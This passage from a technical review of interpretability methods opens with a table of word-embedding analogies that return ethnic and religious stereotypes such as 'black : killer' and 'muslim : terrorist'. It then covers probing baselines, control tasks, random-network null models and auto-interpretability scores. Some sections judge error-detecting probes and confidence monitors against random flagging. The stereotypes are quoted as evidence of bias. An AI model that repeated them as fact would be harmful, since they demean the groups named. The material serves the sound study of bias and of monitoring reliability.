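| caucasian : hillbilly :: asian : yuppie | 3 | 2 | 5.0 |
| asian : engineer :: black : killer | 39 | 7 | 5.2 |
| christian : conservative :: jew : liberal | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| muslim : terrorist :: jew : journalist | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| christian : conservative :: muslim : regressive | 53 | 13 | 9.2 |

A rank of 2 usually means that only an input word ranked higher, so excluding input words would have put the reported answer first. Judging by the average ranks, this is roughly true of three analogies. For the other three, the reported answer was chosen over higher-ranked ones. The results also depend on the direction of the query. When queried for the counterpart of "engineer" for "black", the Reddit embeddings returned "operator", "jockey", "technician" and "welder", with "thief" ninth and "killer" 39th. That list might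 also be relevant to the study of bias, but it supports a different claim from the one in the table.

The third version has new analogies, and only two of its six reported answers have an average rank in the top ten. The reported answer to christian : familial :: muslim : ? was warzone, but Nissim and colleagues found it at an average rank of 7,172, far behind domestic and marital. They could not reasonably reproduce four of the six answers with any of the three solvers. Differences in software may explain some of that gap. Several questions also start from a slur, which is a deeper problem because nobody has said what an unbiased answer to jew : greedy :: muslim : ? would be.

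Small changes in wording also have large effects. "Homemaker" is the top permitted answer for "computer programmer", but it falls to 165th place for "programmer" and 13,374th for "coder". Replacing "caucasian" with "white" moves "lawful" from 13th to 40th.

### Would an unbiased space have returned "doctor"?

The complaint about the exclusion rule assumes that an unbiased space would return doctor. That is plausible, but the same reasoning fails for he : actor :: she : ?, where most people expect actress. Nine of the ten raters for Bolukbasi and colleagues called actress : actor appropriate, and none called it a stereotype. An unbiased space could return a different word here because English has a separate word for a female actor. Hairdresser : barber divided the raters, with six votes for appropriate and five for stereotype. Researchers would have to decide the neutral answer for each occupation,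 preferably before running the query.

Homographs, different words or forms with the same spelling, seem to favour an unrestricted solver, which can return an input word. In an early version of their paper, Nissim and colleagues tried five questions such as eat : ate :: split : ?, where the right answer repeats the third word, and the solver got all five right. It got only one right out of six questions such as finger : hand :: nail : ?, where the right answer was one of the other input words. A solver that mostly returned the third word would get similar results, so the five successes are weak evidence that the vectors encode anything about words such as split.

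The same doubt applies to doctor. By the algebra of the previous section, nurse outranks doctor only if

$$(\text{woman} - \text{man}) \cdot (\text{nurse} - \text{doctor}) > 1 - \cos(\text{doctor}, \text{nurse})$$

Nurse can be much more feminine than doctor and still miss this threshold, just as queen misses it against king. Nobody infers from "man is to king as woman is to king" that the embeddings treat king as gender-neutral. "Man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", the second half of Nissim and colleagues' title, is equally weak evidence of fairness. The restricted solver can never return doctor and the unrestricted one nearly always will, so neither result distinguishes biased embeddings from unbiased ones.

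Nissim and colleagues don't claim that the embeddings are fair, and they recommend publishing the whole top ten, which for doctor is far more informative than a single word. After doctor, the list from man to woman includes gynecologist, nurse, pediatrician and midwife, while the list from woman to man includes surgeon, dentist, cardiologist and neurosurgeon.

### Bias by other measures

Better tests of bias can give a negative result. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had measured in people. Their association test takes two sets of target words, such as female and male names, and two sets of attributes, such as family and career words. It measures how often randomly regrouping the targets would produce an association at least as strong as the observed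 one. If the names were equally close to both sets of attributes, the result would not be statistically significant.

*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compares how strongly embeddings associate occupations with women to women's share of those jobs in the United States. The association rises with women's share, and occupations near an even split have no measurable bias in the embeddings.

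Bolukbasi and colleagues also had evidence of bias that didn't depend on analogies. They projected each occupation's word vector onto the she − he direction, and the projections correlated at .51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations were. This is stronger evidence than the average absolute cosine of 0.08 they found between 327 occupations and a gender direction built from ten word pairs, because random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05.

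Manzini and colleagues' alternative is weaker. They averaged the cosine distance between words for groups and words for stereotypes, and got 0.892 for race, where 1 would mean no similarity. But this average combines all groups and stereotypes. It could be 0.892 even if every group were equally close to every stereotype, so it can't show that the embeddings treat groups differently.

Analogies can also miss bias that is present. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed "hard debiasing", which removes the gender direction from every word that isn't gendered by definition and makes each such word equally similar to he and she. Afterwards, the share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19% to 6%, and he : doctor :: she : ? gave physician instead of nurse. The second result follows almost automatically. The 3CosAdd score of a neutral word x is

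$$\cos(x, \text{doctor}) - \cos(x, \text{he}) + \cos(x, \text{she})$$

and the last two terms now cancel. Among neutral words, the solver simply picks the nearest permitted neighbour of doctor.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the gender bias remains after this procedure. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original vectors and grouped their debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words predicted the lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. Names also kept their associations with family and career, and all three association tests that they repeated gave p-values below .05.

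Some of the clustering may reflect topic, since the extreme words include "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other. A program that screens job applications could still use such topics to favour men without seeing the word "he". Gonen and Goldberg call the analogies "party tricks" and consider this kind of discrimination the real danger.

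## What probe accuracy must be compared with

The classifier Gonen and Goldberg used to recover the gender lean of debiased words was a probe, and its accuracy needs a stricter baseline than chance. A flexible probe can learn many sets of labels from almost any informative vectors, even if the network hasn't organized those vectors by the property being tested. The vectors may also contain other information that predicts the same labels, such as the network's confidence in its output.

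### How a probe can learn the task by itself

A code is lossless if one can recover the original text from it exactly. Suppose a network turns a sentence x into a lossless code h, and we want a label f(x) that depends only on the sentence. Some decoder d then satisfies d(h) = x, so the probe

$$g(h) = f(d(h))$$

gets every label right. It recovers the sentence and then does all the linguistic work itself, so its perfect accuracy tells us nothing about what the network worked out. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the research described below, compares the network to a camera. We can train a classifier to recognize objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes that the camera learned to recognize objects.

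Few real probes have the size or training data to decode a whole sentence, so memorization is the more realistic danger. Suppose a representation separates nouns from all other words but doesn't separate verbs from adjectives. If the vectors also reveal which word they came from, as they usually do, the probe can memorize during training that "sing" is a verb and "green" is an adjective. It will then tell these words apart in the test, and a reader will credit the network with a distinction that the probe learned from its training labels.

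Researchers knew about this risk and often kept their probes simple. Others preferred a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, because the model being studied might encode a useful property in a way that no linear probe can read. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much either kind of probe can memorize.

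### Building a control task

Take the sentence "The dog saw the old saw", in which the last word is a tool. To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging:

1. List the word types, which are words in the abstract. Ignoring capitals, the sentence has six tokens (occurrences of words) but only four types: the, dog, saw and old.
2. Draw a random label for each type from the labels of the real task. Hewitt and Liang used 45 tags and drew common tags more often, so that the label frequencies would resemble the real ones.
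3. Give every token the label of its type, and keep these labels for every sentence in the training and test data.

One possible result is:

| | The | dog | saw | the | old | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | adjective | noun |
| Control label | noun | verb | determiner | noun | noun | determiner |

The researcher draws each word's control label at random and keeps it the same in every context, whereas the real tag of "saw" depends on its context. Because the labels are random, no network could have learned that "dog" is labeled a verb. A probe can predict that label only by identifying the word from its vector and memorizing the label. For words absent from its training data, the probe can only guess.

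Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using about 40,000 sentences with hand-assigned tags. The MLPs had 1,000 units in each hidden layer unless the table gives another number:

| Probe | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
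|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The one-layer MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random labels. Its advantage on real tags could come from its greater capacity, so it is poor evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech in a form that linear probes miss. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the MLP's accuracy by only 0.1 points on real tags but by 12.2 points on random labels. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off some inputs and hidden units during training, slightly reduced the selectivity of both MLPs.

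The real accuracies in the table differ by at most 0.3 points, while the control accuracies differ by up to 29 points. Selectivity here is roughly 97 minus the control accuracy, so it mostly ranks the probes by how poorly they memorize.

The linear and MLP probes also made different errors. The MLP was better at separating adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but it more often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, although the annotators had treated it as part of a singular name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined two cues, the plural ending and the word's use as a name, which a linear probe is less able to do.

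They built a second control task for dependency parsing, which means predicting which word in the sentence each word grammatically depends on. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: pick the word itself, the first word or the last word. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single learned matrix, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. The one-layer MLP got 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7. ELMo may still encode syntax, because learning one of three simple rules for each word may just be easier than parsing. For the same reason, selectivity figures from different tasks are hard to compare.

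### Which layer of ELMo is better?

Several groups had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Selectivity reverses this ranking:

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | first | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | first | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
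| MLP, one hidden layer | second | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The first layer is closer to the stored embeddings, so a probe can identify words from it more easily. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be why probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate, rather than because the layer represents parts of speech better.

This explanation is plausible, but the reversal doesn't prove it. With the linear probe, the second layer is more selective only because control accuracy drops there by 6.0 points, ten times as much as real accuracy. That shows words are harder to identify from the second layer, but not that the layer represents their grammar any better. The blog post concedes this and concludes that the result only reopens the question. The reversal also doesn't occur with a bilinear probe on grammatical dependencies, where the first layer leads on both accuracy (89.7 to 84.5) and selectivity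 (6.7 to 6.2).

### Information and description length

Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a property T:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify a word's tag, and H(T | R) is the average number still needed once we know the word's vector. Apart from sampling error, a probe's average test loss in bits can't fall below H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the vectors contain about the tags. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, and a researcher who prefers a weaker but more selective probe will underestimate that information.

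This is correct about information, but it makes the question of what a network encodes much less interesting. Processing a sentence can't add information about its tags, so any lossless representation, good or bad, contains exactly as much information about them as the raw text does. Most people who probe a network want to find out whether it has made the property easier to extract, which mutual information doesn't measure.

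Voita and Titov (2020) proposed description length as a measure of ease. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels. How many bits must the sender transmit? In their online version, the sender splits the data into blocks and transmits the first block without any model, at log₂K bits for each of its n₁ labels if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block, and so on:

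$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i \ge 1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1)$$

Here p_i is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. A label to which this probe assigns high probability takes few bits to encode, so the total code is short if the probe learns quickly.

In an invented example with 1,000 labels and four possible tags, each label takes 2 bits to encode without a model. If one task becomes easy after 100 labels and each later label takes 0.2 bits, the total is 200 + 180 = 380 bits. If a second task reaches 0.2 bits per label only after 800 labels, the total is 1,600 + 40 = 1,640 bits. Accuracy on a test at the end would be the same for both tasks, but the message encoding the second task's labels is more than four times as long.

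When Voita and Titov measured description length for real and control tags, the control tags needed much longer codes even where the accuracies were close. Hewitt and Liang's results are consistent with this. Selectivity for parts of speech rose when they trained probes on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences, because the real task needs fewer examples than the random one. Description length therefore serves most of the purpose of control tasks without penalizing a probe merely for being able to memorize. It still depends on the type of probe and on how the researcher divides the data into blocks.

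### A probe that fails the control task

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, exposed a different problem. Instead of training a separate classifier, they trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to place before the sentence. GPT-2 then predicted the tag itself, as if it were the next word. Its own weights stayed fixed. They compared this with ordinary probes, and they also ran all three on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights:

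| Probe | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity | Real tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three. With random weights, however, it scores about as well as always answering with the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests it learns very little by itself.

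Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. When GPT-2's weights were randomized, control accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting and from 69.58% to 45.71% for the MLP, so it also depends on the representation. Memorizing a label for each word requires identifying the word, and the trained network makes that easier. The prefix also works through GPT-2's layers, so its 74.48% probably measures what the prefix and the network can memorize together. Selectivity therefore combines the probe's capacity with the ease of identifying words, which also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers.

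High selectivity is evidence against the explanation that the probe merely memorized an arbitrary label for each word. But real tags aren't arbitrary, and words with the same tag tend to have similar embeddings. Giving every word its most common tag is also correct for roughly nine out of ten words in English newspaper text. A probe could therefore learn which region of the space contains nouns and tag most of them correctly without any information about context. That probe would be selective, but its accuracy wouldn't show that the network can distinguish the noun "saw" from the verb.

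Selectivity also does not show that the network uses the property. Li and colleagues partly tested whether GPT-2 uses a property by removing the attention heads most essential to it and measuring how well the model then predicted text.

### Output confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, notes that a probe can pass a control task and still recover only information already available in the network's output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The highest of these is its confidence, and the loss is large when the token that comes next had a low probability. Confident predictions are usually right, so a probe that merely recovers confidence from the activations will predict the loss quite well.

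Partial correlation removes this overlap. If s is the probe's score, l the loss and c the confidence, then

$$r_{sl \cdot c} = \frac{r_{sl} - r_{sc}\, r_{lc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sc}^2)(1 - r_{lc}^2)}}$$

Suppose the score and the loss correlate at .50 with each other, and each correlates at −.60 with confidence (invented numbers). The partial correlation controlling for confidence is (.50 − .36)/.64, or about .22, so confidence accounts for more than half of the apparent relationship.

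Carmichael used the rank version of this formula on linear probes of several models. Entropy in the table below measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all tokens:

| Controlled for | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .514 | .650 |
| Confidence | .289 | .236 |
| Confidence and length of the activation | .289 | .240 |
| The same, plus entropy | .211 | .103 |

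Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and length removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation, with a range from 43.8% to 75.8%. The share removed depends on which controls are used, and adding entropy raises it from 63% to 84% for Qwen. A still stricter control, a small network trained to predict the loss from GPT-2's last layer, left a correlation of .140 at the middle layer, compared with .288 under the standard control. In Llama 3.1 8B, this strictest control left almost no correlation (−.002).

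The paper's practical claim also needs a baseline. If the probe and a confidence monitor each flag 20% of cases, about one error in eight is flagged only by the probe. But a monitor that flags cases at random would also catch some errors that the confidence monitor misses. For GPT-2 on ordinary text, the probe catches 14.9% of all errors beyond those the confidence monitor catches, and the random monitor catches 13.0%.

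Carmichael didn't calculate the random figure for the question-answering tests, and says their results don't establish a margin over random flagging. We can estimate that figure for one test. Qwen 2.5 7B got 40% of its medical exam questions wrong, and 13.4% of these errors were flagged only by the probe. A confidence monitor that flags a fifth of the questions would catch 20% of the errors if it did no better than chance and 50% if it were perfect, leaving 50% to 80% uncaught. Random flagging would catch a fifth of those, or 10% to 16% of all the errors. The probe's 13.4% falls within this range.

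### Predicting whether an answer is right

Many probes are trained to predict whether a model's whole answer is correct. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much hidden states add to a baseline built from output-side information. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a knowledge base, adding the hidden states raised AUROC by .0016 for a Qwen model and .0040 for a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were .0289 and .0596. All four confidence intervals lie above zero, but only Llama's multiple-choice result passed a stricter test that required the whole interval to lie above .02.

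Used alone, the hidden-state probes did better on the identifier task than on multiple choice, but they added less to the baseline. For Qwen, the identity of the identifier by itself gave an AUROC of .9826, which left almost no room for improvement. A paper that reported only the probes' own scores would have made the identifier task look like the stronger evidence of self-knowledge.

Question difficulty could also explain a probe's accuracy. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses three categories of question, with correct-answer rates of 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%. If the categories were equally large, predicting "right" for the first and "wrong" for the other two would be correct about 70% of the time. The hidden-state probe beat the strongest baseline of this kind by 2.4 percentage points overall and lost to it by 2.5 points on obscure questions, both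 within the noise. The paper contrasts correctness with the choice between refusing and making something up. The model's computation determines that choice, so its activations must encode it somewhere. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, so the model need not represent it.

If a probe detects self-knowledge, it should do better on a model's own activations than on those of another model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this by training classifiers on different models' representations of a question. In the standard evaluation, another model's representations predicted a model's correctness about as well as its own did. They suspect that the models tend to get the same questions right, which would hide any self-knowledge. Until someone separates question difficulty from self-knowledge, such a probe's accuracy is equally good evidence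 that it detects either one.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that false answers drawing on real associations with the subject of the question produced hidden states much like those behind true answers, and standard detection methods failed on them. The hidden states behind false answers without such associations formed distinct clusters and were easy to detect. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge. A probe could therefore score well on a test set full of false answers without such associations, yet not detect falsehood itself.

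### Position in the text

A token's position can also predict the labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had models solve problems step by step and saved the hidden state at every token. They then copied one state at a time into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. A state counted as "recovering" if the model then gave the right answer. A linear probe on single states predicted this label well, but earlier states recovered the answer more often than later ones, so the probe might have learned only a state's position in the chain.

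They adapted control tasks to this problem. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by working out the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that each position keeps its success rate but the link to individual questions disappears. The average AUROCs over 25 tasks were:

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
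|---|---|---|
| Real | .836 | .796 |
| One random label per position | .615 | .599 |
| Real labels shuffled within positions | .552 | .532 |

The shuffled control better measures how much position explains. For Llama, the probe beats chance by .34, and position accounts for about .05 of that. The probe beat the shuffled control in all 50 combinations of task and model, although its AUROC was only .524 on one causal-reasoning task with Qwen. Position therefore explains little of this result. But the controls don't cover the text of the chain, so the probe might partly detect that the model has just written down the answer.

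The same experiment shows that a probe can decode a property without identifying what the network uses. A classifier gives weight to some coordinates only to cancel noise in others. The probes' weight vectors had a median cosine of about .30 (Llama) and .23 (Qwen) with the direction along which recovering and failed states differ, so the weights are a poor guide to the network's own computation.

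Mehrafarin and Konstas intervened on hidden states, using directions built from average states. Turning a single hidden state raised Llama's accuracy on immediate answers from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached by reasoning step by step. This comparison favours the intervention because they used the correct answer to select the states from which they built each question's direction. When they averaged the directions over a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

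### The input text

Some researchers have claimed that models can monitor their own activations. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), a model saw example sentences with labels computed from its own activations and then had to label new sentences. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, noticed that a model could predict many of these labels without access to the activations. For example, one set of labels came from a probe trained to detect ethical violations, and the sentences described actions, so a model could do well by judging whether the actions were unethical.

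Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the model's activations, but one that no longer matched an obvious property of the sentences. The accuracy of two Llama models then fell close to that of always giving the most common label. For labels based on the main directions of variation in the activations, their probes trained on the input embeddings alone did about as well as the models or better.

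They also re-examined work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) on conflicting beliefs. A prompt might contain evidence that the capital of France is Rome, while the model had learned that it is Paris. The labels summarize how strongly each answer is present across the model's layers. Singh and colleagues gave a linear probe only the stored embeddings of "France" and "Rome", without the rest of the prompt. It had to choose among three labels for each answer:

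| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, learned answer | Llama 3 70B, contradicting answer | Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | Gemma 3 27B, contradicting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | .42 | .57 | .42 | .57 |
| Model, from labeled examples | .46 | .54 | .48 | .42 |
| Probe on two embeddings | .50 | .55 | .57 | .50 |

The probe did better than the model in every column, by .01 to .09. For the contradicting answer, neither beat always guessing the most common label, though both had learned from balanced examples, which makes that baseline harder to beat. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the model saw 30 examples and the probe trained on 450, half of the data. The probe's accuracy shows that the input is enough to predict the labels this well, but not that the model relied on the input in the same way.

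Singh and colleagues count labels as evidence of introspection only if the hidden states carry information about them that the input does not. No unaltered model can literally meet this condition, because its hidden states are a function of its input, and so is any label computed from them. Since the input already contains all the information, the condition makes sense only for classifiers of limited power. It can hold literally when a researcher changes the activations from outside. The shuffled-label result has a similar limit, since an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few examples. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, which is a weaker claim than that models can't introspect.

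### Do hidden states contain more than the output?

Gekhman and colleagues (2025) argue that language models hold more factual knowledge internally than they express in their outputs. For each question, they pair correct answers with incorrect ones and define knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. They measure external knowledge with scores from the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge with scores from a probe on its hidden states. In three open-weight models that answered factual questions from memory, internal knowledge was on average 40% higher. For some questions, the probe scored every correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

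The 40% is a relative gap, so a rise from .50 to .70 would count as 40% even though it is 20 percentage points. The probe is also trained on labeled answers, while the output probabilities are used without that training. Part of the gap could come from what the probe learns about plausible answers from the labels, and a control trained on the same labels but given only the input text would help measure that part.

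*Revealing economic facts* (2025) supports Gekhman and colleagues. A linear model trained on hidden states from a few dozen labeled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The result held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The paper also reports that a linear model trained only on other statistics could estimate a new one more accurately than the written answers did. This weakens the objection about labels, because the linear model can't have learned the target values from them, though it may still have learned something general about how places or companies differ.

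The gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's own accuracy depends heavily on how answers are read from the model's output. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers over fifty labeled questions, then scored new answers along that direction. On a set of school science questions, this method reached 44.7% accuracy for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 66.5% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Computing the probability of each answer's text separately, without labels, gave 35.0% and 44.4%. For questions with four options, 35.0% is only ten points above guessing. Another common method shows the model all the options and compares the probabilities of their letters, which can give a very different score for the same model.

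These results are consistent with the small gains in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* because the comparisons differ. A probe can rank answers much better than raw output probabilities do and still barely improve a predictor that already combines several features of the output.

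## Random networks and random features as baselines

Control tasks randomize the labels and keep the network unchanged. Researchers can also keep the labels and the analysis, and fill the network, its input or part of their own tool with random numbers. The result is a null model, a system known to lack the property in question. Premise 2 of the argument behind most findings is that a system without the property would score low, so the premise fails if the null model scores about as high as the real system.

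Whether a random network is a suitable null model depends on the claim being tested. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still contain information about its input, because each word gets its own vector and layers of random weights usually keep different vectors different. A copy of BERT with random weights is therefore a fair null for the claim that training taught BERT to represent sentiment, but a poor one for the claim that sentiment can be decoded from BERT's activations, since that may be true of the random copy too.

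| Null model | Random part | What stays the same | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | All weights | Architecture and text | Training produced the result |
| Redrawn weights | All weights, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Also the scale of the weights | Training did more than change that scale |
| Redrawn layers | Weights of the layers only | Stored embeddings | The layers add something to the embeddings |
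| Random input embeddings | A new vector at every occurrence of a word | Trained layers | The result depends on which words the text contains |
| Shuffled activations | Which values occur together | The values of each single coordinate | The result depends on how coordinates combine |
| Random dictionary directions | An SAE's directions | The trained network | Training the SAE found better directions than chance |

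Untrained weights often differ in size from trained ones, so a gap between a trained and an untrained network may partly reflect that difference. Drawing the random weights to match the trained weights' statistics removes that explanation. A random rotation of the activations preserves every length and angle, so as a baseline it can only test claims about individual neurons.

### A dead fish and a random BERT

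In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain that appeared to respond. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the test by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on a BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 film reviews and averaged its activations over each review. They then correlated each of the main directions of variation in every layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p < .05, though the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

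According to the paper, a correction should remove the correlations, but the probe's result is harder to dismiss. Averaging a random network's activations probably preserves a rough record of which words a review contains, and a probe can learn from its labels that "awful" goes with bad reviews. The probe then finds real information about sentiment, but that information comes from the review's words rather than from anything BERT learned.

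The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result would change with another sample or random seed, or the researchers tested many things and did not correct for it.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, for example when researchers look for a single direction and the concept doesn't have one.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
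- **Mismatch between measure and claim.** The researchers measured one thing and claimed another, such as measuring decodability and claiming computation.

The random BERT case involves both estimation error and mismatch. Null models are a good remedy for mismatch but do little about non-identifiability, which the paper treats as the deeper problem. In its example, a tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output stays correct when only one of the nodes is switched off, so three explanations fit the normal behaviour perfectly: A produces the output, B does, or both do. Comparison with a random network can't help choose between them, but an intervention can. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0.

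### Probing against a hundred random networks

To turn the comparison into a test, the paper runs the same analysis on B random networks and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If 7 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, then p = 8/101, or about .08. If none do, p = 1/101, or about .01, the lowest value possible with 100 networks. Twenty networks are enough to get below .05 if none of them match or beat the trained one.

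Much of three standard probing results disappears under this test. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies, and by a much smaller margin than over always guessing the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information, since much of it is available from the words themselves and remains after they pass through random layers.

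The third result concerns Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that linear probes can read a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on its name. The new experiment used Pythia 160M, from a family of open models, and kept the trained embeddings but gave the layers random weights. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² (the share of variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts) of about .45, and after all the random layers R² was still about .38. The trained layers improved on this baseline only slightly, though by the last layer the difference was about 25 times the spread among the random networks. So the model does build some spatial structure in its layers, but a reader who compared the probe only with guessing would credit those layers with much that was already in the embeddings.

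The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment, since BERT's advantage over random networks grew in later layers and a larger sample might confirm that advantage. Sentiment in film reviews is also a poor task for comparing BERT with random networks, because individual words reveal so much of it. As the paper suggests, a property that can't be read linearly from the words would make a useful contrast.

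### How to score a description

SAEs produce far too many latents for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually leave both the describing and the checking to language models:

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and collect passages on which the latent has high values.
2. Show these passages to a language model and ask it to describe what they have in common.
3. Give the description and further passages to a language model and ask it to predict where the latent is active.
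4. Compare the predictions with the latent's actual values.

The result is the auto-interpretability score. Bills and colleagues (2023) originally had the language model predict the latent's value at each token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true values. That takes a lot of compute, and two versions that need less are now common. In "detection", the language model picks out the passages that contain an active token. In "fuzzing", every passage has some tokens marked, and the language model judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones.

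All versions measure whether a description predicts a latent's activity, not whether the latent is interesting or whether the network learned it. A latent that is active only on the word "papers" is very easy to describe, so it can get a nearly perfect score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varies the text, the random draw of examples, the describing model and the wording of the description, and finds that such choices dominate the variation in scores.

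### Trained and random Pythia models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with the same model at initialization and with two versions whose weights were re-randomized, one of which kept the trained embeddings. As another control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a word. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing, measured as AUROC.

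In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped at the layers tested. The control was close to chance. Results were similar for detection and for measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations. The untrained models differed from the trained ones more than the redrawn models did, probably because redrawing preserves the scale of the weights.

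The control rules out the simplest explanation, that the language model can write a high-scoring description of anything. When a word had no consistent vector, descriptions stopped predicting activity. The score does depend on regularities in when a latent is active, but not much on whether training produced them. It also barely depended on the size of the dictionary. On the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with only two latents per coordinate had clearly worse reconstructions than one with 64, but similar auto-interpretability scores.

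The scores overlap less in the smallest model, where the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Heap and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. The sizes would fit this explanation. With 64 latents per coordinate, the smallest model's SAEs have about 33,000 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, while the largest model's have about 262,000. But the very small SAE's good scores count against it.

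### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the latents of random networks to be simpler, so they measured how widely each latent spreads its activity over different tokens. If π(v) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token v in its top-activating examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$$

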